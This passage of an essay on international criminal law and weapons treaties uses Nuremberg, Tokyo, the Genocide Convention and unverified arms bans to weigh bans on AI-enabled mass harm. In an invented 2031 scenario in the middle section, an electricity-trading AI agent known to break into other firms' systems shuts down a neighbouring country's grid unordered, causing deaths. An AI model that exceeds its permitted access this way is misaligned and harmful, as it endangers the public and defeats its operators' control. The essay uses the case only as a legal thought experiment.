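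If Stimson was right, the Nazi leaders knew what the world thought of aggression and went ahead because they expected to get away with it. That supports punishing them, but it also weakens the case that a ban can deter people without enforcement.

### The victors as judges

All the judges at Nuremberg came from the four powers that had written the Charter. One of these, the Soviet Union, had invaded eastern Poland in 1939 under a secret agreement with Germany. The League of Nations expelled it that December for attacking Finland, but no Soviet leader faced trial.

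Stimson answered that the defendants chose their own lawyers, who saw all the documents and had 20 days for closing arguments, while the prosecution had three. The outcomes also varied. Cassese's *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law* records twelve death sentences and seven prison terms, and the judges acquitted three other men. The trial was clearly more than a formality, but its fair procedure doesn't explain why only the losing side was tried.

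Selective prosecution is unjust, but it is weak evidence that there was no ban. A murderer is still guilty even if the police ignored another murderer. Selective prosecution is more worrying when the same governments choose the judges and write the list of crimes, since they can then shape the law to fit the people they have caught.

The Tokyo judges faced this difficulty and never quite resolved it. In *The Law*, the second chapter of their 1948 judgment on Japan's wartime leaders, the majority called the tribunal's Charter "decisive and binding", but also insisted that victors may set up courts only within the limits of international law. If so, someone must check whether the Charter stayed within those limits. The majority did this by declaring complete agreement with the Nuremberg judges, explaining that reasoning the matter afresh in different words might only invite controversy.

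Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge on the Tokyo tribunal, agreed that the victors could create a court and decide which acts it would examine, but he argued that they could not create crimes. The judges therefore had to ask, for each charge, whether the act had been criminal under the law in force at the time. Pal thought that crimes against peace and crimes against humanity both failed this test (Nakajima 2011, *The Tokyo Tribunal, Justice Pal and the Revisionist Distortion of History*). Eight of the eleven judges supported the majority judgment, and Pal's dissent ran to more than 1,230 pages, according to the National WWII Museum's *Justice Radhabinod Pal and the Tokyo Tribunal*.

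Pal read the Pact much as the German defence did. As Barclay summarises it, he considered the Pact little more than a gentlemen's agreement, because it neither made aggressive war a crime nor held individuals accountable. He suspected the real rule was that "only a lost war is a crime". He also asked why Japan's puppet state in Manchuria was criminal when European empires had long taken over other people's countries and called them protectorates. He thought punishing the losers under new law would teach governments that winners may disregard the law, and would not discourage war.

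Pal voted to acquit every defendant, which made him a hero to Japanese nationalists, but Nakajima shows that they misread him. He accepted that the court could try ordinary war crimes, because these were already crimes when the war began. He called the evidence of Japanese atrocities "overwhelming", and acquitted the defendants only because he didn't think the prosecution had proved they were personally responsible.

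The dissenters had different objections. According to RSIL's *Reading the Political*, the Dutch judge, Bert Röling, accepted that aggressive war was a crime but criticised the majority's explanation of why. The French judge, Henri Bernard, dissented mainly over procedure and the absence of Emperor Hirohito.

### Why the war crimes charges stand on firmer ground

Pal, the Nuremberg judges and most of the critics agreed that people could be tried for war crimes. Stimson noted that hardly anyone challenged those charges, and even the German defence admitted that the customs of war could make an individual answerable to a foreign power. By 1939 soldiers had fairly precise rules about what not to do. German domestic law contained most of those rules, and courts had punished people for breaking them.

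A leader planning an attack had no comparably clear definition of aggressive war to go by. Even the Nuremberg judges never defined it. They treated Germany's seizures of Austria and Czechoslovakia as acts of aggression but not as aggressive wars, apparently because nobody had fought back, though the judges didn't give that reason. States didn't agree on a definition of the crime for the ICC until 2010.

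The sentences fit this pattern too, since neither tribunal condemned anyone to death for aggression alone. The Nuremberg judges convicted Rudolf Hess only of crimes against peace and of conspiring to commit them, and they sentenced him to life in prison.

Convicting individuals of aggression was probably retroactive in part. The Pact had made the wars unlawful, so nobody could claim to have acted within the law, but treating a state's breach as a person's crime was new. On 11 December 1946, the UN General Assembly affirmed the Nuremberg principles in resolution 95(I). This came eight weeks after the executions, so it couldn't cure any unfairness to the men who had been hanged. The UN's legal experts later wrote the principles down in the International Law Commission's *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950), but they saw their task as formulating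 the principles, not judging whether they were good law. Still, any leader who planned an aggressive war after 1946 had been warned that he could personally stand trial for it.

### Genocide, where the text came first

On the same day, the General Assembly took the more useful step of declaring genocide a crime under international law, in resolution 96(I), for which private individuals, officials and statesmen were all punishable. Nuremberg had left a gap that might have let a government escape punishment for exterminating its own citizens in peacetime. The judges had considered crimes against humanity only in connection with the war, so, as Stimson observed, they set aside the persecution that took place before it began in 1939.

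An Assembly resolution doesn't normally create binding law, so the members also asked for a treaty. The Genocide Convention of 1948 supplied most of what the Pact lacked. Article I makes genocide a crime in peace and in war. Article II defines it as any of five acts, such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group or preventing births within it, committed with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. Article III adds conspiracy, incitement, attempt and complicity. Article IV makes rulers as punishable as anyone else, and Article V requires states to provide effective penalties.

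Delegates had the most trouble agreeing on the court. During the drafting, they struck out the reference to an international tribunal, then restored it in a weaker form that gave the tribunal jurisdiction only over states that accept it. UN committees drafted statutes for such a tribunal in the early 1950s, but the General Assembly set the project aside in 1954, and it remained stalled because of the Cold War.

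| | Hague Convention, 1907 | Kellogg-Briand Pact, 1928 | Genocide Convention, 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act named as a crime | No | No | Yes |
| Act defined | Yes, in detailed rules | No | Yes |
| Individual guilt | Only in passing | No | Yes |
| Penalty | Compensation between states | None | Left to national law |
| Court | None | None | National courts or a future tribunal |
| Earlier trials for the same conduct | Yes | No | Mostly under other names |

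When the Security Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal in 1993, the UN Secretary-General advised that it should apply only rules that were beyond doubt part of customary law, so that nobody could object that the acts had not been crimes when they were committed (*nullum crimen sine lege*). The ban on genocide easily met that test, and the drafters copied the 1948 definition into the tribunal's statute. They did the same in 1994 for the Rwanda tribunal, which the Council set up about four months after the killing ended.

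The 1998 judgment against Jean-Paul Akayesu shows the difference. The judges observed that the ban on genocide was customary law and that Rwanda was a party to the Genocide Convention, so genocide was already a crime there in 1994. They didn't need an analogy with the Hague Convention or a collection of old resolutions. They still had to decide what the ban covered, as courts do with any law. Hutu and Tutsi shared a language and a culture, so it wasn't obvious that the Tutsi were a separate ethnic group. The judges relied partly on the fact that Rwandans' identity cards recorded the Tutsi as one.

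Other charges at these tribunals had a weaker basis. In 1995 Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, argued before the Yugoslavia tribunal that breaches of the rules for civil wars weren't international crimes, since no treaty said so. The appeal judges rejected this. They cited Nuremberg and looked for clear rules and for state practice showing an intention to punish people who broke them. Their reasoning followed the Hague analogy but paid much more attention to state practice.

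A clear definition can also be too narrow. Resolution 96(I) covered the destruction of political groups, but the Genocide Convention left them out. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge killed well over a million people in Cambodia, most of them from the Khmer majority and many for political reasons. In 2018 a UN-backed court convicted two surviving leaders of genocide, but only for attacks on the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. The judges dealt with the rest as crimes against humanity and war crimes.

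### What Article 15 requires

The modern rule on retroactive punishment is in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966. States may not suspend the rule even in an emergency.

Under the first paragraph, a court may not convict someone of an act that was not an offence "under national or international law" at the time. It also may not impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied then, and if lawmakers have since reduced the penalty, the offender gets the lighter one. Because the paragraph includes international law, a government can't protect its officials by keeping an atrocity legal at home.

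The second paragraph still allows people to be tried for acts that were criminal when committed under "the general principles of law recognized by the community of nations". The drafters wanted to prevent the new rule from being used to discredit the Nuremberg and Tokyo judgments. Some delegates thought the paragraph unnecessary because the first one already covered international law. Others worried that it could be read too broadly. In 1952, West Germany attached a reservation to the nearly identical clause in the European Convention on Human Rights.

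The second paragraph can be read narrowly, as only confirming that unwritten law counts, or broadly, as letting a court convict people of anything the world had strongly condemned. The broad reading would bring back the weakest part of the Nuremberg argument, so a careful prosecutor would rather not depend on it.

Neither paragraph requires the court to have existed when the defendant acted. A ban that sets no penalty causes more difficulty. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention but had never set a punishment for genocide in its own law, so in 1996 its parliament limited prosecutions to acts already punishable under the penal code, such as murder. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute, judges had to consult the sentencing practice of Yugoslav courts. Both solutions worked, but a maximum sentence in the original ban would have made them unnecessary.

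### The blackout case under two different bans

This invented example is the hardest form of the infrastructure case. In 2031 a company releases an AI agent that trades electricity. The company's tests have shown that the agent sometimes breaks into other firms' systems to finish a task, and the chief executive has read the results. That winter the agent gets into a neighbouring country's grid controls and shuts the grid down, and several hundred people die of cold. Nobody ordered the attack. In 2035 states create an international court that can try AI-enabled mass harm and give it power over earlier acts.

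Suppose that in 2028 both countries joined a treaty modelled on the Kellogg-Briand Pact, in which they "condemn the use of AI to cause mass harm and renounce it in their relations with one another". The executive's lawyer could file Stahmer's motion almost unchanged. She could argue that only states made the promise, and that the treaty defined no crime and set no penalty. She could add that nobody used AI to cause the harm, so it's doubtful that even the state broke the treaty.

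The prosecutor would have to rely on general principles. These would give him a strong case if someone had ordered the blackout, because killing people deliberately is a crime everywhere. They would help him much less with a reckless release, because although many countries punish reckless killing, they disagree about how great the risk must be and how far a person is responsible for a chain of events he didn't control. If the executive's own country had a manslaughter law that covered his conduct, a court could try him under it without applying any law retroactively. Otherwise, he might well go free.

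Now suppose the 2028 treaty had made it a crime for any person to release an AI agent while knowing of a substantial risk that it would disable essential services, if deaths resulted. Suppose it also set a maximum sentence, required every party to add the offence to its own law, and allowed any later court with jurisdiction to try it. The prosecutor would still have to prove what the executive knew and that the agent caused the deaths. But the argument about retroactivity would be settled quickly, even though the court was not created until 2035, because the executive could have read the offence and the penalty before he approved the release.

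The precise text has a gap, much as the Genocide Convention leaves out political groups. If the agent escaped while the company was still testing it, nobody "released" it. Article 22 of the ICC's statute requires judges to read the definition of a crime strictly, not to extend it by analogy, and to resolve any ambiguity in the accused's favour. A court with the same rule would have to acquit. The drafters could avoid this by covering anyone who develops, tests or operates such an agent, but they would have to anticipate the problem in 2028.

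The treaty would also not have applied to the executive if his country had not joined it, unless customary international law or that country's own law already made his conduct criminal. And the governments that set up a court can decide that it cannot try earlier crimes. The states that founded the ICC gave it no power over anything done before July 2002, even genocide, which had been a crime for decades.

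## Did earlier weapons bans work when nobody could check them?

A well-drafted ban can make a later trial fair, but preventing the blackout would be better. Governments have adopted several weapons treaties without inspectors, so these treaties are a good place to look for evidence that an unpoliced ban can prevent harm.

An army may leave a banned weapon unused because of the ban, or because it considers the weapon useless, dangerous to handle or likely to provoke retaliation in kind, so disuse alone doesn't show that the ban worked. Goldsmith and Posner use the term "coincidence of interest" for cases where states follow a rule only because it matches what they would have done anyway. This is especially likely with weapons bans, since governments find it easiest to ban weapons they never wanted.

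### Balloons and bullets

In 1899, delegates to a peace conference at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, proposed the time limit. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), he thought bombs dropped from balloons were so inaccurate that they might hit people unconnected with the fighting and give the attacker no practical advantage. He also expected the technology to improve.

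Aircraft improved quickly, and by the time the conference met again in 1907, France and Germany had steerable airships. A new version of the ban was adopted by 27 of the 44 states there, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out. In 1911 Italian airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya. The new version is still formally in force, because it runs until the end of a third conference that never met. But it applies only to wars among its parties and lapses once an outsider joins, so it restrained nobody in either world war. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that it "is not binding and will not be observed".

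The ban on bombing from balloons held only while bombing from the air was useless. In 1907 France proposed forbidding attacks on undefended towns "by any means whatsoever", so the rule depended on the target rather than the weapon. It still applied after aeroplanes replaced balloons, but it did little to protect the cities of Europe and Japan in the Second World War.

The 1899 conference also banned bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body" and so tear larger wounds. Britain had used them in India and Sudan, and its delegate claimed that ordinary bullets didn't stop a determined opponent there. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban. Most other governments gave up little by supporting it, since few armies besides Britain's used such bullets in combat.

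Britain's later conduct is better evidence that the ban mattered. It had not accepted the declaration when it went to war with the Boer republics of southern Africa later in 1899, yet it went back to ordinary bullets, and it joined the declaration in 1907. Bad publicity probably had a lot to do with this. But Britain had defended the banned bullets mainly for use against Africans and Asians, and the Boers were white, so it might not have used them in that war anyway.

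In *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, Coupland and Loye (2003) reported knowing of no proven violation despite many years of accusations, and suggested that the treaty could be regarded as effective. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, considers it less effective. She writes that many colonial powers claimed the ban covered only wars among European nations, and that weak enforcement undermined compliance. Coupland and Loye also point out that bullets can cause very large wounds without expanding, so an army can respect the treaty's wording and still defeat its purpose.

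### Poison gas and the fear of reprisal

Another declaration of 1899 banned projectiles made only to spread poisonous gas. Even so, the great powers had limited stocks of chemical weapons in 1914, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013). In April 1915 the German army released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders, which technically weren't projectiles, and soon both sides were firing gas shells.

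Governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which is barely a page long and bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Delegates added germ weapons at the last minute. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, recounts that a Polish general, Kazimierz Sosnkowski, warned them that anyone could make such weapons cheaply and secretly, and that nobody could control where an epidemic spread. The American delegate had no instructions on germ warfare but found it so "revolting" that he agreed immediately.

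The Protocol lets states make and store the weapons. It binds the parties only "as between themselves", and many governments added reservations saying they would no longer be bound if an enemy or its allies used gas first. In effect, these governments promised only not to use gas first. The Protocol had no inspectors, and its penalty for a gas attack was that the victim could lawfully retaliate with gas, which worked only if the victim had gas to use.

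Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons, apparently without reservations, before Italy invaded in October 1935. Ethiopia had no chemical weapons. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) describes how Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas, which burns the skin, on soldiers who were often barefoot or in sandals. It cites a Soviet estimate that gas caused 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties, but says reliable numbers will probably never exist.

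Italy argued that it could use gas in retaliation for Ethiopian war crimes, such as using expanding bullets. The timing counts against this excuse. *Force versus law* (1998) shows from Mussolini's messages that he was already justifying gas as a last resort on 27 October 1935, but didn't mention the enemy's methods until 28 December.

Inspectors would have added little in Ethiopia, because foreign doctors described the gas wounds, Ethiopia sent the League of Nations repeated protests, and European newspapers reported the attacks. But the League acted by consensus, and Britain and France saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. Carnevale (2023) writes in *Proteste inascoltate* that Ethiopia's complaints about gas met "unconditional opposition" from the great powers. Italy did not officially admit using gas until 1996.

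The main powers then fought the Second World War almost entirely without gas on the battlefield, although all of them had it. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a history of Allied policy, explains that the Allies would have used gas only if the enemy had used it first. Germany feared retaliation too, but *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) adds that Germany was short of raw materials, hadn't put many of its newest agents into usable form and was winning without them. Revulsion can't explain German restraint, since the same government murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. Japan used gas in China, which couldn't retaliate with gas.

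Armies had practical reasons to give up gas. It drifts with the wind, masks protect against much of it, and attackers have to advance through ground they have just poisoned. The essay *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) questions the popular view that armies gave it up because they had become too moral to use it.

But Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that fear of reprisal doesn't explain everything either. The war in the Pacific supports their argument. By the summer of 1945 Japan had little ability to strike back at American cities, and some American officers wanted to use gas to drive Japanese soldiers out of caves and bunkers. The United States never did. It hadn't even ratified the Protocol, although President Roosevelt had promised not to use gas first.

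The Protocol may have helped most by setting a simple rule. The American economist Thomas Schelling later observed that both sides can understand "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. A simple rule helps enemies who already fear each other, but it does much less for a country whose enemy doesn't fear it.

Iraq showed this again in its war with Iran in the 1980s. It had been a party to the Protocol since 1931, yet it used mustard gas and then nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja. UN experts had confirmed the use of gas by 1984. The Security Council condemned it but imposed no sanctions for it, largely because powerful governments didn't want Iran to win. The attacks did lead to better procedures. Zanders notes that the Protocol gave the UN Secretary-General a legal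 basis for a mechanism to investigate such allegations, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Geneva Protocol* (2008) describes a 1989 conference in Paris where governments reaffirmed the ban.

### The Soviet germ programme

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, each party promises never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins unless their type and quantity fit a peaceful purpose. Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion, because the purpose decides whether a flask of anthrax is vaccine research or an illegal weapon. The convention gives nobody the right to inspect. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the convention a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

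The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then violated it. Within about two years of signing, its leaders had created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the laboratory and said so in 1980, but it couldn't send anyone to inspect it, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian scientists then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory in April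 1979.

### Did the ban reward the cheat?

The Soviet germ weapons programme is the best example for critics who say that unverified bans disarm honest states and protect cheats. The United States had destroyed its germ weapons while the Soviet Union was building the largest arsenal of them in history.

But President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. The American government thought them unreliable, and it had nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack. It therefore gave up little by obeying the convention, even though the Soviet Union was cheating.

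The charge that the ban protected a state that was cheating is better founded. Signing the treaty made the Soviet Union look respectable, and Western governments learned the scale of its programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. But the Soviet Union probably wouldn't have done less without a treaty. It had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s its biologists were urging the leadership to catch up with Western genetics. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement.

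Secrecy also disadvantaged the Soviet Union, which couldn't use the programme as an open deterrent while denying that it existed.

The objection is therefore weaker than it seems for germ weapons, but it would be much stronger for a weapon that the side that obeyed the ban needed, such as autonomous drones.

The convention did less to end open germ warfare programmes than its defenders claim. The United States had already stopped its own, and South Africa and Iraq ran secret programmes in the 1980s, although South Africa had joined the convention in 1975 and Iraq had signed it in 1972. Defenders also say the convention made the stigma against such programmes lasting, and no government today claims a right to have germ weapons. An American president who wanted them back would have to withdraw from the treaty publicly or violate it secretly.

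Stigma can work inside a government as well as between governments. Once a weapon is shameful, ambitious officers don't build careers on it, and few officials want to ask for money to develop it. If a government uses it anyway, other governments can agree on a response more easily because they don't have to argue about whether the act was wrong. But stigma depends on people caring what others think of them. It didn't stop the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo from trying to spread anthrax in 1993 and releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A group that wants to terrify the public may even find a stigmatised weapon more attractive.

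Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to the convention that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. The first argument is hard to dismiss. Fluegel says some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon. But even imperfect visits might have forced a programme the size of the Soviet one to hide more and produce less. The parties still can't agree. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that Russia blocked the agenda of their December 2025 meeting, which ended after a single day.

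### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Parties may not use such weapons or transfer them to anyone, but the protocol doesn't forbid developing them or require inspections. It also exempts blindness that is a side effect of other military lasers, such as those that measure the distance to a target.

No army is known to have used a blinding laser in war before the ban, but a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale in 1995, and the American army had prototypes. Since the ban, there has been no confirmed case of a state blinding enemy soldiers with a weapon that the protocol forbids. Pilots have reported lasers pointed at their aircraft, but it is hard to show that anyone designed those lasers to blind permanently.

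Armies also gave up little by accepting this ban. A laser that blinds a soldier does little that a rifle can't, an enemy could soon copy it, and armies kept the lasers they wanted. Nobody can know whether they would have used blinding lasers without the ban.

The events before the vote are better evidence than the lack of later reports. The United States had resisted a ban for years, but in 1995, as the Red Cross and other campaigners pressed for one, the Pentagon dropped its opposition and the army cancelled one of its laser weapons. So the campaign probably changed what the army bought. It helped that no general yet depended on the weapon and few companies made money from it.

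### What inspectors changed in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how much difference inspectors make. It bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks compliance. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, which no ban without inspectors has matched.

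Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when, in August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia proposed a deal. Syria then joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which an international mission removed for destruction.

Price (2013) argued at the time, in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, that the gas attack in Syria was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons, partly because both sides in the war denied responsibility. Lying about using gas suggests that a government recognizes gas as unacceptable, though it may only fear an air strike. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) added that the use of gas had moved other countries to act when more than 100,000 casualties had not.

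His optimism now looks premature. Syrian forces dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns, and in April 2017 they used sarin at Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people, although Syria was supposed to have given up all its chemical weapons. Chlorine was especially hard to control because it is an ordinary industrial chemical. International investigators blamed the government for several attacks. Russia then vetoed renewing the investigators' mandate, and the main penalties were Western sanctions, two rounds of missile strikes and, in 2021, the loss of Syria's vote in the OPCW.

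Inspectors removed most of Syria's arsenal and helped establish who had used what remained, much more than the League did for Ethiopia. But in Ethiopia, Iran and Syria, outsiders knew gas was being used and weren't willing to do enough to stop it. Lack of information was the main obstacle only in the Soviet case.

### When does an unchecked ban hold?

The table compares the conditions that seem to matter most. Its judgements are rough, and there are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributed.

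| Case | Military value to the user | Could outsiders see a breach? | Could the victim reply in kind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons and aircraft | Low in 1899, high soon after | Yes | Often | Held until the weapon became useful |
| Expanding bullets in war | Low | Usually | Yes | Mostly held |
| Gas between the main powers, 1939–45 | Moderate | Yes | Mostly | Held |
| Gas in Ethiopia and Iran | High | Yes | No, or barely | Failed |
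| Soviet germ weapons | Uncertain | Hardly | Not with germs | Failed to stop production |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Usually | Yes | Has held so far |
| Gas in Syria, with inspectors | High against rebel towns | Yes | No | Stock mostly destroyed, attacks continued |

Bans held when the weapon was of little use or when the victim could retaliate with the same weapon. Being able to see violations helped only if someone was willing to act on them. A clear rule probably helped too, because enemies could follow it without trusting each other's interpretation.

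Trabucco's essay for the Hoover Institution lists four obstacles to regulating military AI. States disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, civilian software can have military uses, rivals fear falling behind, and algorithms leave few physical traces for inspectors to count. These obstacles apply more to some AI-enabled harms than to others.

Most governments would gain little from an engineered epidemic, and the stigma against biological weapons is already strong. A ban on governments using AI to make them therefore has a fair chance of preventing their use. It is less likely to prevent secret research, since using a model to help design a virus is even easier to hide than Biopreparat was. Private attackers like Aum Shinrikyo remain the bigger worry.

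Attacks on infrastructure meet fewer of the conditions. Everyone notices a blackout, but the victim may not know whom to blame, and a state can prepare the attack with the same access to foreign networks that it uses for spying. Two governments that could each shut down the other's grid might still restrain one another, as the main powers did with gas, but this mutual threat wouldn't restrain an agent acting without orders.

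Autonomous weapons are the hardest to ban because armies want them. Trabucco warns that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power, and aircraft are a clear precedent. Outsiders can see that a drone killed someone, but its wreckage may not show whether a human approved the strike. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would probably fail, as the balloon declaration did. A narrower ban, such as one on machines designed to hunt people rather than vehicles or missiles, would be more like the laser protocol because armies could keep most of what they value. But the laser protocol was adopted before any army relied on the weapon. Autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield, so governments may have little time left to follow that example.

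## What do statistical studies show about treaties without enforcement?

The weapons bans are too few, and too different from one another, for researchers to separate a treaty's effect from other influences. But states have signed more than 250,000 treaties, and social scientists have used some of them to estimate how countries would have behaved without a treaty. The results mostly count against the idea that a ban will work without enforcement, though they are less conclusive than the headlines suggest.

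### What 224 studies found

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to collect every statistical evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Only 82, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies.

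The researchers found that trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended, but they found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. A ban on AI-enabled mass harm would belong with the humanitarian or security treaties.

They also compared the designs of treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, and only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, defines these mechanisms in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as provisions under which a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific consequence. Expelling a country from a treaty body counts, so outcasting would too. Trade treaties worked with or without such provisions, perhaps because countries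 wanted the trade anyway.

A finding of "no effect" means that the range of plausible estimates included zero. This can happen because a treaty did nothing, because it helped in some countries and hurt in others, or because too few good studies exist to tell. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in their policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". But they also advise that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a result that partly reflects missing research.

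The finding about enforcement has a similar weakness. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. If so, treaties with enforcement would look more successful even if the penalties deterred no one.

Hoffman's *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, reports that studies found much smaller treaty effects when they measured from ratification rather than signature, and none when they measured from entry into force. A treaty's penalties normally can't apply before it is in force, so fear of them probably doesn't explain the early effects. Hoffman and Poirier credit the negotiations, which bring officials, campaigners and journalists together. Alternatively, governments may sign a treaty when they have already decided to change.

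### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a hard test for unenforced law. A government that tortures its own citizens does not directly harm other governments, so those governments have little reason to retaliate.

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) examined 166 countries over nearly forty years. She and her assistants used the US State Department's annual reports to score each country from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (widespread torture). Parties to the Torture Convention averaged 2.70 and other countries 2.76, almost no difference. On a genocide scale from 0 to 5, parties to the Genocide Convention averaged 0.074 and other countries 0.093.

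These averages don't show what effect the treaties had, since rich and peaceful countries may join more treaties and also torture fewer people. Hathaway therefore compared each country's score with the score expected from its wealth, wars, population, level of democracy and previous year's score. She found no treaty whose members reliably behaved better than expected, and several whose members seemed to behave worse. Parties to the Genocide Convention, for example, had worse genocide scores than expected, though this result was no longer statistically significant when she dropped the controls for lasting differences between countries.

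Her explanation is that signing a treaty also expresses a position. If other governments reward the signature and nobody checks compliance, a repressive government can sign to relieve pressure for real change. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* describes much the same "paradox of empty promises", but adds that the growing legitimacy of human rights helps campaigners improve governments' conduct anyway.

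Hathaway does not claim that treaties cause abuse. Countries with worse records may be more inclined to join, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined. Full democracies that joined the Genocide Convention did better than expected, although those that joined the Torture Convention did worse.

The data may also have made treaties look worse than they were. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors have become stricter over the decades, so a government that behaves the same as before gets a worse score. After correcting for this, he found in 2018 that countries in the Torture Convention treated people better than countries outside it. This seriously challenges the pessimistic findings, though it doesn't settle whether the treaty caused the better treatment.

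### Who joins a treaty?

The biggest difficulty in all these studies is that states choose which treaties to join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 states are careful and 50 are reckless. In a given year, 10% of the careful states and 60% of the reckless ones break a certain rule, whether or not a treaty exists. A treaty then opens for signature, and mostly careful states join.

| | Joined | Stayed out |
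|---|---|---|
| Careful states | 40 | 10 |
| Reckless states | 10 | 40 |
| States that break the rule | 10 of 50 (20%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The treaty seems to have cut violations by more than half, but it did nothing. The careful states would have behaved well anyway.

The error can also make a very effective treaty look harmful. Suppose 40 reckless states join for the good publicity, along with only 10 careful ones, and the treaty halves each member's chance of breaking the rule. About 25% of members would still break it, compared with 20% of outsiders.

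To measure a treaty's effect, researchers need to compare members with outsiders that are equally careful. But they can't directly observe how careful a government is, so they have to use clues such as democracy, wealth and past conduct. These may not reveal a government's private intention to comply.

Hathaway's own data contain a likely example. Under Article 21 of the Torture Convention, a state can let other members file complaints against it. States that accepted this averaged 2.06 on the torture scale, much better than the 2.85 of those that hadn't. The advantage disappeared once she took other differences between the states into account. Apparently the states with the least to fear from complaints agreed to allow them.

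Political scientists have argued about how much selection explains. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the rule mostly screened for governments that were ready to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed von Stein's statistical method. They agreed that selection is a real problem but argued that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. That is plainly right, since a treaty can improve compliance even among states that were already inclined to comply, but it leaves open how large the improvement is.

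Comparing members with outsiders can also hide a treaty's success because, as Simmons notes, states that have not ratified it may adopt its rules anyway. The United States followed the Geneva Protocol's ban on poison gas in the Second World War without being a party to it. In a comparison of the two groups, its restraint would look like evidence that the Protocol made no difference.

Studying one treaty before and after its adoption avoids having to compare members with non-members. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used this method to study global cigarette consumption and found no sign that the treaty had made it fall faster. But the method depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued without the treaty, and it can't easily separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other changes in the same years.

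### Courts and campaigners at home

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons gave the most developed account of how a treaty without international punishment might still work. She argued that the pressure to comply comes from a government's own citizens. Once a government ratifies a treaty, legislators have to consider it, lawyers can cite it in court, and campaigners can demand what the government has already promised.

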